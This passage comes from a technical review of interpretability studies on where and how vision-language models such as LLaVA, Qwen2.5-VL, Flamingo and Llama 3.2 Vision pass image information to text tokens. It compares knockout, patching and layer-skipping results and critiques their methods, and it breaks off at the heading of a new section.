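In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied where in the sequence the information about an object is. They replaced selected image tokens with an average image token, computed from 50,000 other images, before the first layer of the language model, then checked whether LLaVA-1.5 could still identify an object it had identified before. The table gives the share of correct identifications that the model lost.

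| Image tokens replaced | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches (12.6 on average) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's patches and those next to them (33.4 on average) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| 40 tokens that a gradient method rated most important | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 random tokens | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Neo and colleagues report in their abstract that object identification drops by over 70% when object-specific tokens are removed, but that figure requires removing the neighbouring patches too. Removing only the object's own patches eliminates a third of identifications or less, probably because the image encoder has already mixed each patch with its surroundings, so the patches around a cup contain some of the information about it. Even so, the information is quite local. Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on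 a few background tokens with unusually large vectors, which store a summary of the whole image in some encoders. Replacing those tokens reduced LLaVA-1.5's identifications by about 5% at most.

The choice of images made a local result somewhat more likely. The objects covered only 2 to 4% of the picture, and the researchers kept only images in which masking the object with noise made the model fail. This would tend to exclude objects that the model could guess from their setting, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor.

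Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the image positions. In later layers, many positions gave words for what their patch showed. A patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross". But most of an object's positions did not give its name. In LLaVA, across 170 images with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's positions gave the correct word at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33 (counting the input as a layer). In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was only 6.5%, again at a late layer. The researchers picked the best layer separately for each image, so the share at any fixed layer would be lower.

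Decoding a word from an image token with the logit lens also doesn't prove that the model uses that word. In a picture of apples, the lens decoded numbers from some background tokens, and these seemed to be counts of the apples. Replacing those tokens at the input didn't change the model's description, and the lens still decoded the numbers.

The states at image positions also come to resemble the language model's own representations. According to *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a small number of the language model's features can describe these states precisely, but only from the middle layers onwards. A feature is a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to recognisable content.

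### How much do the image states change?

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) argues that image tokens already carry rich meaning when they enter the language model and change little for most of its depth, and that text tokens draw information from them only near the end. An earlier version, *Process-then-Retrieve*, also argues that this late retrieval explains cases in which a model's expectations from language override the image.

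Shanbhag and colleagues mainly studied PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and receives 1,024 image tokens. The vectors at the image positions kept nearly the same direction from one layer to the next until about layer 11. After that, the cosine similarity between successive layers declined to about 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. The researchers also copied the image vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the same run. This hardly changed the model's output. The divergence from its normal distribution over next words was 0.20, where 0 means no difference. Doing the same at the text positions gave a divergence of 34.23.

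The patching results could instead mean that the needed image information has already moved into the text tokens by layer 15 of 18. Replacing the image states would then have little effect on the output, however much those states had changed. When the researchers copied the early image states into the middle layers, the divergence was higher, at 0.89. The comparison with text is also uneven because the text positions included the answer position, and overwriting that position just before the end erases most of the model's computation of the next word.

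The attention measurements have a similar weakness. Shanbhag and colleagues report that an average image token in PaliGemma-3B gets much less attention than an average text token in every layer, with only a small rise near the end. But with 1,024 image tokens, an average weight of 0.0005 would add up to about half of all the attention. They also found that image positions in Qwen2-VL-2B give no attention to text, which they interpret as a bias of the model. But the text came after the image in their prompts, so the causal mask prevented image positions from attending to it.

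The observation that image states change slowly still holds. It is compatible with the logit lens results, since a cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, and several steps of that size can add up to a large change. Meaning can also be present before the logit lens detects it. Shanbhag and colleagues cite *LatentLens*, a 2026 paper by Krojer and colleagues, which found that image tokens at the input already resemble the states that words reach in later layers. A later section covers experiments that freeze the image tokens, which test more directly whether a model needs to update them.

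### A disagreement about the direct route

Neo and colleagues also used knockout, on 100 hand-picked questions such as "What is on the bed?", but got different results from Zhang and colleagues for the direct route. They stopped the answer position from attending to the object's patches and neighboring patches. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance to 82% of normal, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. So when the model names objects, some of the information seems to go straight from the image to the answer position.

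The two groups used models from the same family, so the architecture can't explain the difference, but their tasks and prompts differed. Three of the six GQA question types name two possible answers in the question, whereas Neo and colleagues asked open questions and started the model's reply with "It is a". Performance stayed at 67% with the object's patches cut off from the answer position in every layer, so the information must also have reached that position by another route.

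Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve the disagreement in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, using three tasks: recognising an object, stating where one object is relative to another, and locating an object within the image. Each task had a synthetic version, with coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with mostly natural photographs. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they repeated the key experiments on InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and larger Qwen3-VL models.

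Their main method was activation patching with pairs of images. Suppose that the first image shows a circle and the second a square, with the same question for both, and that the experimenter copies states from the square run into the circle run. With ỹ as the answer for the second image, the score is

R = (P_patched(ỹ) − P_original(ỹ)) / (P_second(ỹ) − P_original(ỹ))

If the probability of "square" is 0.02 in the circle run, 0.92 in the square run and 0.47 after patching, R is 0.5. Unlike adding noise or blocking attention, patching replaces the model's states with others it produces in normal use.

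### The task and the prompt affect the route

In one version of the experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the states of the question tokens in every layer and left the image tokens unchanged, so the question tokens carried information about one picture and the image tokens about another. The first column of numbers in the table gives the share of answers that matched the picture represented in the question tokens. The other two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from separate knockout experiments that blocked attention in all layers.

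| Task and images (Qwen3-VL-4B) | Answers that followed the question tokens | Answer position blocked from image | Question tokens blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location, natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

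The answer almost always followed the image tokens for recognition, as it would on the direct route, but it followed the question tokens for spatial relations. When one layer was patched at a time, replacing the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but not in later ones, after the information had reached the question tokens. The pattern held for Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The recognition results for natural images come from small samples, with only 61 pairs for the 4-billion-parameter model.

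In the location task, visual information took a different route for each kind of image, except in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which used the text-mediated route for both. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the routes differed because natural scenes contain distractors, so the model first has to find the object the question names. That is plausible, but the image pairs also differed in other ways. The synthetic pairs moved a single shape between four positions, while the natural pairs were mirror images with the answers "left" and "right".

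When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens began to carry the object's identity in the recognition task, although accuracy was about the same. Rewordings that did not change the form of the answer had no such effect. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues, who used GQA questions that name two options, found the text-mediated route, while Neo and colleagues, who used open questions, found the direct one.

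### What blocking a route shows

The recognition results in the table seem contradictory, because the answers followed the image tokens, yet cutting the answer position off from the image did no harm. Salazar and colleagues' explanation is that the question tokens also take up information about the object, and the model falls back on it when the answer position can't draw on the image directly.

To test whether the question tokens carry the visual information, researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of pure noise and inserted the question-token states from a run with the real image. For natural images, the model recovered the correct answer in 81.9% of recognition cases and about 95% of relation and location cases. For synthetic images, it did so in every case. These figures cover only questions the model had originally answered correctly, and they treat the highest-ranked permitted word as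 its answer. For the location of synthetic shapes, the model's top choice among all words was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, but the correct side still ranked above the other three, so the question tokens did contain the position.

Knockout can therefore show what a model is able to do without a connection, which isn't always what it does when the connection is open. Salazar and colleagues give this as a general warning about ablation, meaning any experiment that removes a part and measures the effect. It weakens one conclusion from the LLaVA experiments. Zhang and colleagues saw little change when they blocked the direct route, but the model may have been using that route before they blocked it. Their evidence that the text-mediated route matters is stronger, because blocking it lowered the probability of the answer.

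Patching pairs of images is also limited because it makes two sources of information conflict and records which one the output follows. In a normal run both sources agree, and the one that the output didn't follow under patching may still contribute.

The fallback also seems to work better in some models than in others. When Salazar and colleagues blocked LLaVA-1.5-7B's question tokens from attending to the image, its accuracy at recognising shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, even though the direct route was still open. Blocking the direct route instead lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Neither block lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B on the same task. It is therefore risky to base general claims about concatenation on the LLaVA family, which supplied much of the early evidence.

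### The tokens between the question and the answer

A prompt usually contains a few tokens besides the question and the answer position. In LLaVA-1.5, the word "ASSISTANT" and a colon mark where the model's reply begins, and the colon is the answer position. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that these role tokens matter a great deal. They asked ten concatenation models to name the main object in a photograph and tested which text tokens needed access to the image. They blocked access by replacing the image's keys and values with averages, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal than setting attention to zero does.

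In LLaVA-1.5-7B, giving only the answer position and two role tokens (pieces of the word "ASSISTANT") access to the image preserved 97.7% of the correct answer's score, measured with only the most important attention heads switched on. The words of the question received almost no information from the image. Kim and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the question first moves to the role tokens and the answer position, which then collect the relevant visual information. They also point out that if only the answer position is blocked from the image, as in Neo and colleagues' experiment, the role tokens can still collect visual information and pass it on.

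This complicates the division into a direct and a text-mediated route. Salazar and colleagues left role tokens and other special tokens out of both their patching and their knockouts. Some of the visual information they count as direct may have passed through these tokens, as may some of the information that still reached the answer position when they blocked it from attending to the image. They raise this possibility to explain why blocking the answer position from attending to the question tokens had so little effect in Qwen3-VL-4B.

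Counting gives a similar result to recognition. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) patched Qwen2.5-VL-7B using 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of black dots. Up to layer 15 of 28, replacing the image tokens often changed the model's count. After that, the image tokens' influence dropped sharply, while the influence of the prompt's last token, which belongs to the role marker, rose to a peak at layer 23. The question's words had a negligible effect throughout. In logit lens readings, the correct number appeared among the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26 and became the most likely by layer 27 or 28. The images were as simple as the synthetic shapes for which Qwen3-VL-4B used the direct route, so counting people in a crowded street might work differently.

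### Models that pass the image through one token

Training can change the flow of information much more than the task or the prompt does. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares models built from an existing language model with two trained from scratch on images and text together, Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3. Those two can also generate images. In all of these models, a special end-of-image token follows the image tokens in the sequence.

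Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the end-of-image token in one test and to all the image tokens before it in another. They tested each model on 2,000 examples per dataset. Higher scores are better, but questions and captions are scored on different scales.

| Model | Task | Normal score | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
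| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | Questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pixtral | Captions | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, the text gets most of its visual information from the end-of-image token, which comes after the image and so can attend to all of it. Blocking this token did more damage than blocking every image token. LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral relied little on the end-of-image token, because their text draws on many image tokens. Emu3's captions depended mostly on the end-of-image token, but when it answered questions, blocking the image tokens did more damage than blocking the end-of-image token.

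LLaVA-OneVision's score of 0.00 is suspiciously low. Many questions in this dataset have yes-or-no answers, so a model without access to the image should still get some right by guessing. The block probably did more than hide the image, and may have left the model unable to give a sensible reply. Pixtral's 0.37 looks more like guessing. The contrast between the models doesn't depend on the 0.00 score, since it also appears when only the end-of-image token is blocked.

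Serra and colleagues found the same contrast with patching, which doesn't block anything. They took the state of the end-of-image token from a run on a picture of one animal and inserted it into a run on a picture of another. At the most effective layers, this made the first animal more probable than the second in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

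The study suggests three causes for the narrow gate: training from scratch, training to generate images, and using an image encoder that captures local detail instead of meaning. Training to generate images can't be enough on its own, because Janus and VILA-U, two other models in the study, also generate images but have no such gate. Both started from a trained language model. Chameleon and Emu3, which have the gate, were both trained from scratch and both use an encoder that captures local detail, so the comparison can't show which of these two features matters more.

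The gate depends on training as well as on where the tokens sit. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text. The models learned to get visual information from other tokens, and blocking the end-of-image token afterwards harmed their performance much less. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left the gate in place.

More conventional concatenation models also differ from one another. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports that when a written statement contradicted the picture, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. With the logit lens, LLaVA's choice became visible in the middle of the network, while Qwen's answer flipped abruptly in a late layer. The knockouts in *FG-TRACER* and layer-skipping experiments by Palacios and colleagues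 also examine differences in depth, and a later section uses them to compare the two designs.

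## How does visual information travel when text reads the image through cross-attention?

Researchers have looked inside enough concatenation models to show how much they differ, but inside very few cross-attention models. Flamingo's developers published some measurements of their 3-billion-parameter version, and outside groups have mostly studied Llama 3.2 Vision. Lee and colleagues considered two older open models, OpenFlamingo and Otter, but chose Llama because the older ones use far fewer visual features and perform worse. With so few models studied, it is often hard to tell whether a finding results from the cross-attention design or from the particular model.

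### Flamingo's gates

A cross-attention layer whose gate is near zero adds almost nothing to the text, so Flamingo's trained gates may show where the image enters. Alayrac and colleagues plotted the absolute values of the gates throughout the training of Flamingo-3B. These values grew quickly from zero in all 24 cross-attention layers and tended to become larger in later layers. Alayrac and colleagues take the growth as a sign that all the layers use visual information.

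The trend with depth is harder to interpret, as they acknowledge, because the activations that the gates multiply may also vary in scale with depth. A gate of 0.2 applied to a vector of length 30 adds a vector of length 6, and so does a gate of 0.6 applied to a vector of length 10. Nothing in the architecture fixes this scale. If W is the layer's output matrix and m is the weighted average of the image values, then

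(tanh(a) / 2) · (2W)m = tanh(a) · Wm

so a layer with half the gate and twice the matrix makes exactly the same contribution. How much that contribution matters also depends on the length of the text state that it joins. The larger gates in later layers are therefore weak evidence that those layers draw more on the image. Even the growth from zero shows only that every layer adds something, not that the answer depends on it.

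### Where Flamingo needs its cross-attention layers

Training the model with cross-attention in fewer places is a better test. Alayrac and colleagues did this with Flamingo-3B, on a shorter training schedule than the final models had. They tested each version with four worked examples in the prompt. The overall score is the average, across five benchmarks, of the model's result divided by the best published result. The table also shows results for three of the benchmarks: COCO (captions), VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and OKVQA (questions that require knowledge from outside the picture).

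| Position of the cross-attention layers | Overall | COCO | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every language layer | 70.7 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 42.1 |
| At every second layer | 68.2 | 83.7 | 55.8 | 41.0 |
| At every fourth layer | 68.8 | 82.3 | 55.1 | 42.7 |
| One layer, in the middle | 59.8 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 38.1 |
| In a new stack after the last language layer | 63.1 | 79.2 | 50.8 | 36.1 |

A model with a single cross-attention layer in the middle reached 85% of the full model's overall score. Some of that score doesn't depend on the image, since a language model can guess many answers from the question alone. Some of the loss may also come from the model's smaller size, 2.0 billion parameters instead of 3.2 billion. Still, the model can answer many questions without accessing the image repeatedly. Captioning scores fell more, by 17% on COCO compared with about 10% on VQAv2 and OKVQA.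 The small differences in the table mean little, because Alayrac and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation, and the version with cross-attention at every second layer scored slightly lower than the one with half as many cross-attention layers.

The last row shows results for grafting, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds new layers on top, with both self-attention and cross-attention, so the image enters only after the frozen layers. This version had about as many parameters as the full model, so its lower score isn't due to size. Its score dropped most on OKVQA, by 14%, compared with 8 to 11% on the other four benchmarks. The grafted model was better at captions than the model with one layer in the middle, but worse on OKVQA.

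This fits the idea that visual information has to arrive early enough for the frozen layers to use it. If a question asks which country a pictured dish comes from, the frozen layers may store the answer, but they can't retrieve it until the text states contain the dish's identity. In the grafted model, the new layers would have to supply the answer or extract it from text states computed without the image. Alayrac and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

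### Four stages in the 11-billion-parameter Llama

*Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision*, a 2025 study by AImageLab, was the first systematic analysis of information flow in Llama 3.2 Vision. It used attention knockout on open questions about photographs (VQAv2), multiple-choice questions about photographs (Visual7W) and questions about documents (DocVQA). The accompanying code, *MLLMs-FlowTracker*, runs the 11-billion-parameter version of the model, keeps only the questions it answered correctly, and blocks the four connections listed earlier one at a time.

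The paper describes four stages. The model first processes the meaning of the question, then combines it with the image in the early to middle layers. It next does task-specific reasoning on the combined representation, and finally predicts the answer.

*FG-TRACER* applied nearly the same blocks to the same model. When Saporita and colleagues cut the last token off from the text, the answer's probability dropped in the early layers and again after most of the fusion. They inferred the first and third stages from these two drops. The drops show that the last token needed the text in those layers, but knockout can't show directly what it needed the text for, so a label such as "reasoning" is the researchers' interpretation.

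The architecture also fixes part of the order, since the first three layers can only process text. The finding that fusion happens mainly in early to middle layers is more informative, because the model has cross-attention layers as late as index 38, so fusion could have happened later. But as with any knockout, a small effect from blocking the late layers doesn't prove that they normally contribute nothing.

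For documents, AImageLab found that fusion comes later, after the model has processed the question further. This may be because the image features are fixed, so only the text states can make a cross-attention layer select what is relevant to the question. These states have passed through three language layers at index 3 and 11 at index 13. If an invoice shows several dates and the user asks when payment is due, a query computed at index 3 may not yet represent the question well enough to pick out the right date.

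Other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the delay. Documents contain small print, and questions about them often require copying several tokens from the page. Having to recognise written words probably isn't enough to cause the delay, because Saporita and colleagues found that fusion began in the first cross-attention layers even for questions about text in photographs. The delay is also hard to measure precisely, because consecutive cross-attention layers are an eighth of the model's depth apart.

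### Switching off layers in the 90-billion-parameter Llama

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies concatenation models, but it also tests which cross-attention layers the larger Llama 3.2 Vision needs. Twenty of this version's 100 layers are cross-attention layers, spaced as in the smaller version, at indices 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 98. The researchers left only some of the 20 active and measured the model's scores as percentages of its normal scores, using up to 5,000 questions per benchmark. Four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and two, VQAv2 and GQA, use open questions. CV-Bench tests spatial understanding.

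| Active cross-attention layers | Number active | Multiple choice | Open questions | CV-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 65 | 11 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 103.5% |
| All except those | 9 | 34.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Between 15 and 65 | 10 | 104.1% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| All except those | 10 | 38.4% | 48.0% | 50.1% | 44.6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because each leaves ten cross-attention layers active. Keeping the middle ten preserves nearly all of the model's performance, while keeping the other ten loses more than half of it. The position of the layers therefore matters a great deal, and half of them seem nearly dispensable after training.

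The outer layers may contribute even less than the 39.5% and 44.6% suggest. The concatenation models that Palacios and colleagues tested still got between 51% and 60% of their normal scores on the two open-question benchmarks without any image. Llama with only its outer cross-attention layers got 45% or 48% of its normal score. The proper baseline would be Llama's own score without an image, but these numbers don't show that the outer layers alone provide useful visual information.

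The increase to 103.5% comes entirely from the multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores on open questions and CV-Bench fell by about 3%, so the result doesn't show that the outer layers generally make the model worse. Some of the increase may come from a change in how the model phrased its answers. In the same study, the unmodified Llama scored 0.0 on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, probably more because of how it phrased its answers than because of what it could recognise. POPE isn't part of the averages in the table, but phrasing could also affect the multiple-choice scores.

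The averages cover only seven benchmarks, and the last row's average covers only five because that row lacks results for the English and Chinese versions of MMBench. The open questions are a safer comparison because every row includes them. Deactivating the layer at index 13 as well as the other outer layers reduced the open-question score from 96.8% to 94.3%, and adding it to the outer group raised that group's score from 45.0% to 48.0%. This layer seems to matter, but only slightly.

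The outer group combines two or three early layers with seven late ones, and the two sets may fail for different reasons. The early layers might extract too little from the image because their queries come from text states that have had little processing. The late layers, from index 68 onwards, might extract enough but leave too few language layers after them to use it, as may have happened in the grafted version of Flamingo.

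These results are compatible with AImageLab's account of the smaller Llama. The range from 15 to 65 corresponds in relative depth to indices 6 to 26 in the 40-layer version, where the cross-attention layers are 8, 13, 18 and 23. AImageLab also located fusion in the early to middle layers. However, the two groups used different methods on different models. Leaving only those four cross-attention layers active in the smaller model would be a more direct test.

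### Dropping image features after the first layer

Lee and colleagues asked which visual features the cross-attention layers need. They plotted the attention weights for a 384 by 384 pixel image in the 11-billion-parameter Llama. Within a layer, most of the attention from different text tokens went to the same features, and this pattern changed little from one cross-attention layer to the next.

If all the layers favour the same features, the first one can identify the features that the others need. This is the idea behind their method, Trimmed Llama, which requires no further training. For each attention head h in the first cross-attention layer, it adds up the attention that feature i gets from all m text tokens:

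pᵢʰ = Σⱼ αᵢʲʰ, for j = 0, …, m − 1

Each head then selects a fixed share of the features, taking those with the highest totals. The program keeps every feature that at least one head selected and removes the rest from all later cross-attention layers. With 1,601 features and a share of 15%, each head selects 240, but the program keeps more than 240 in total because the heads don't all select the same ones.

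The heads largely select the same features. Together, the model's 32 heads kept between 14% and 21% of the features, depending on the benchmark. If each head had selected 5% independently and at random, together they would have kept 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If they had all selected the same ones, they would have kept 5%.

The table shows how performance changed. SEED-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions, MMVP tests models on pairs of images that CLIP has trouble distinguishing, and LLaVA-Bench requires open-ended replies.

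| Model and features kept | Share of features left | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11B, all | 100% | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 11B, top 15% for each head | 37–49% | 71.4 | 1,669.1 | 45.3 | 88.3 |
| 11B, top 5% for each head | 14–21% | 62.3 | 1,586.1 | 33.0 | 83.5 |
| 11B, every second feature | 50% | 71.8 | 1,627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| 11B, random half | 50% | 67.0 | 1,537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |
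| 90B, all | 100% | 76.3 | 2,029.2 | 56.7 | 92.0 |
| 90B, top 15% for each head | 46–52% | 75.4 | 2,065.2 | 56.6 | 92.2 |

Both versions could lose half or more of their features after the first cross-attention layer with little effect on these scores. Removing about 85% lowered them substantially, especially on MMVP, where the answer depends on small visual differences. Trimming saves time because the later layers don't compute keys and values for the removed features. With about 40% of the features left and requests processed in batches of 32, the time to the first token fell by 26%.

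The evidence is weaker that the model needs the particular features that get the most attention. Keeping every second feature worked almost as well as selecting features by attention, and on SEED-Bench it scored slightly higher, though with more features left. As in LLaVA-1.5, the neighbours of a removed patch may contain much of the same information. On MME and LLaVA-Bench, selecting by attention gave better results while keeping slightly fewer features. A stronger test would remove the features with the most attention and keep the others. If performance held up just as well, the attention pattern would be a poor guide to where the useful information is.

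The method also does not show how much the first cross-attention layer contributes. The program removes features only after that layer, at index 3, has used them, so the text states still get information from the whole image there. In principle, that layer could transfer everything the answer requires, and removing half the features from later layers would then have no effect.

The experiments by Palacios and colleagues make this unlikely for the 90-billion-parameter version. That model did not perform well when only the cross-attention layers at indices 3 and 8 and the last seven were active, but it did nearly as well as normal without the layers at 3, 8 and 13. Most of the visual information it needs must therefore enter through the middle layers, which had only about half of the features in the trimmed model. So the attention weights at index 3 can help select features for the later layers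 even though the model hardly needs what that layer adds to the text.

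## Do image and text combine at the same depth in both designs?

The depth of fusion did not follow the design in the one study that ran the same knockouts on both. Saporita and colleagues tested two concatenation models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and one cross-attention model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. Visual information entered the text tokens early in LLaVA and Llama and later in Qwen. Palacios and colleagues argue from other experiments that fusion happens mainly in the middle layers in both designs. The two results are compatible, but partly because "middle" can cover more than half of a network.

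### One protocol on three models

Saporita and colleagues tested the models on answering questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), captioning photographs (COCO 2014) and answering questions about charts (ChartQA). For the charts, they told the models to reason step by step before giving a final answer. They analysed only examples that the model got right. There were about 2,000 per model for TextVQA, 2,000 for COCO and about 2,000 for ChartQA, except for LLaVA, which had only 400 for ChartQA. In each test, they blocked one kind of connection in a window of nine layers and used the length-normalised score described earlier to measure how the answer's probability changed.

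A chart answer averages 125 tokens, so without the normalisation, small losses on each token would multiply into a near-total loss. When Saporita and colleagues left it out for Llama, the patterns were still visible for short answers but obscured for captions and reasoning chains.

The score is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show which ones a block affected. Suppose a block cuts the probability of two of the 125 tokens, perhaps the two that name the tallest bar, to a hundredth of its original value and leaves the rest unchanged. The score is then about −7%, much the same as for a block that slightly lowers the probability of every token.

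| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Token concatenation | Cross-attention | Token concatenation |
| Layers | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Fusion (image to text) | Two stages, from the earliest layers | One stage, from the first cross-attention layers | One stage, from the middle layers |
| Last token's attention to itself | Negligible effect | Negligible effect | Strong effect in the earliest layers |
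| Last token's access to the image during captioning | Matters after fusion, less in the last layers | Matters from fusion to the end | Matters from fusion to the end |

The two stages in LLaVA match what Zhang and colleagues had found with shorter answers. In its final layers, Qwen depended more on direct access to the image than the other two models did, whatever the task.

The design alone can't explain the differences among the three models. LLaVA and Qwen both use token concatenation but differ from each other, and Llama, which uses cross-attention, resembles each of them in some ways. Llama starts combining image and text early, as LLaVA does, but has a single stage, as Qwen does. It also resembles LLaVA in the last token's attention to itself, and Qwen in late access to the image during captioning.

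The design may still have an effect. Three models are too few to separate its effect from those of their other differences, and a larger effect of the language model or the training could hide it. The comparison also relies on the shapes of curves, and Qwen's curve is the most blurred because nine layers are almost a third of its depth but less than a quarter of the others'.

It is also less certain than it looks that Llama has only one stage. A nine-layer window includes the cross-attention layer at index 3 whenever its centre lies between 0 and 7, and the one at index 8 whenever its centre lies between 4 and 12. If Llama took up one kind of information at index 3 and another at index 8, the two drops would therefore appear as one. Three-layer windows would separate them. Saporita and colleagues report the same overall pattern with three-layer windows, but they don't give a separate result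 for each cross-attention layer. Llama's first three layers have no access to the image, so nothing in Llama can correspond to the earliest part of LLaVA's first stage.

### What the three models share

In all three models, cutting the last token off from the image lowered the probability of the caption even in layers after most of the fusion, so the models still used the image directly at that stage. The same happened with TextVQA, where the answer often has to reproduce small letters exactly. In all three models, the last token also depended on the other text tokens in the early layers and again after fusion. The TextVQA patterns were the same for right and wrong answers.

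For the charts, Saporita and colleagues ran a second test in which they gave the model its own finished reasoning as input and measured only the short final answer. Blocking the question and the reasoning from accessing the image now had much less effect, which means the final answer came mostly from the written reasoning. The effect was minimal in Llama and Qwen, while LLaVA still depended somewhat on the image.

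The examples in the supplement suggest that once the model has written out its reasoning, it hardly needs the chart to answer, because it only has to copy a number it has just written. One chain of reasoning ends by subtracting 676 from 879 to get 203, and the final answer is 203. Another gives the largest yellow bar a value of 72, and the final answer is 72. These examples don't show that the models would ignore the image if the chain were wrong or incomplete.

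Saporita and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's remaining dependence reflects weaker reasoning. LLaVA's 400 examples may also be a poor match for the other models' 2,000, because many of the chart questions it answers correctly may not need the chart. In separate tests by Palacios and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 18.8% on ChartQA with the image and 12.4% without it.

Saporita and colleagues also measured the effect on individual words. In Llama's chart answers, blocking the text's access to the image lowered the probability of "examine" by up to 77% and of "look" by 70%, but that of "the" by only 7%. In its captions, the probability of "showcasing" fell by 79% and that of "image" by 0.3%. LLaVA and Qwen showed similar contrasts, with large drops for words such as "another" and "while" and small ones for "of" and "to". They conclude that words for spatial, temporal and procedural relations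 depend on the image, while articles and prepositions depend on language.

Their conclusion about function words is the safer of the two. A 77% drop for "examine" can hardly mean that the model got the word's content from the picture, since nothing in a bar chart makes "examine" a better word than "study". The sentence can continue in several ways at such a point, and any disturbance may change which one the model produces. The analysis also kept only the most frequent words, which excludes most names of objects. One caption describes a toucan in a cage, but the word listed as visually dependent is "showcasing". A word can also describe something visible and still show only a small drop. LLaVA's "food" lost only 1%, because it usually follows "a plate of", and the image has already influenced the choice of "plate".

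### Where concatenation models need the image

Palacios and colleagues investigated which layers of a concatenation model combine image and text. They studied six such models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, on 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. They used two interventions. Knockout stopped all text tokens from attending to the image in a range of layers. Layer skipping did the same, but also copied the image states from the start of the range to its end, so the layers in between did not process them. Comparing the two separates the transfer of visual information from its processing at the image positions.

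They scaled the scores so that 1 is the normal model and 0 is the model without the image. When they skipped layers from the input upwards, all the models kept more than 90% of their performance with the first six layers skipped, and fell to the level of guessing only when about half the layers were skipped. Skipping five layers at a time did the most harm around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision-4B, and almost none near the input or output. With text-only prompts, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers brought performance close to guessing, perhaps because those layers assemble pieces of words into concepts, a step that image tokens do not need.

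In LLaVA, the knockout and the skipping did damage at the same depth, which suggests that the model processes the image and transfers it to the text at the same time. OneVision-4B seems to process the image for several layers before transferring it to the text. Between about layers 6 and 12, cutting the text off from the image did no harm, but skipping the image states' own processing did a lot of harm. Llama has no image positions in which to do this early processing, so any such processing has to happen in its image encoder. Two models could therefore combine image and text at the same depth but differ in how much they process the image in the layers before that.

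The results for LLaVA's early layers seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues' knockouts, which did the most damage in those layers. Both can be true, because an answer can lose more than half of its probability and still be the most likely one. The early stage therefore shows up in measures of probability but mostly not in measures of accuracy.

*ViCA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading. The researchers switched off the text's attention to the image in one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. By this measure, the important layers were 0 and 1, 7 to 11, and 14, which again form an early group and a later one. When the text could attend to the image only in those eight layers, the model kept 93.5% of its average score without retraining. It kept 63.0% when the text could attend to the image only in the other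 24 layers, and 46.2% when it could not do so in any layer.

### Measuring alignment with information imbalance

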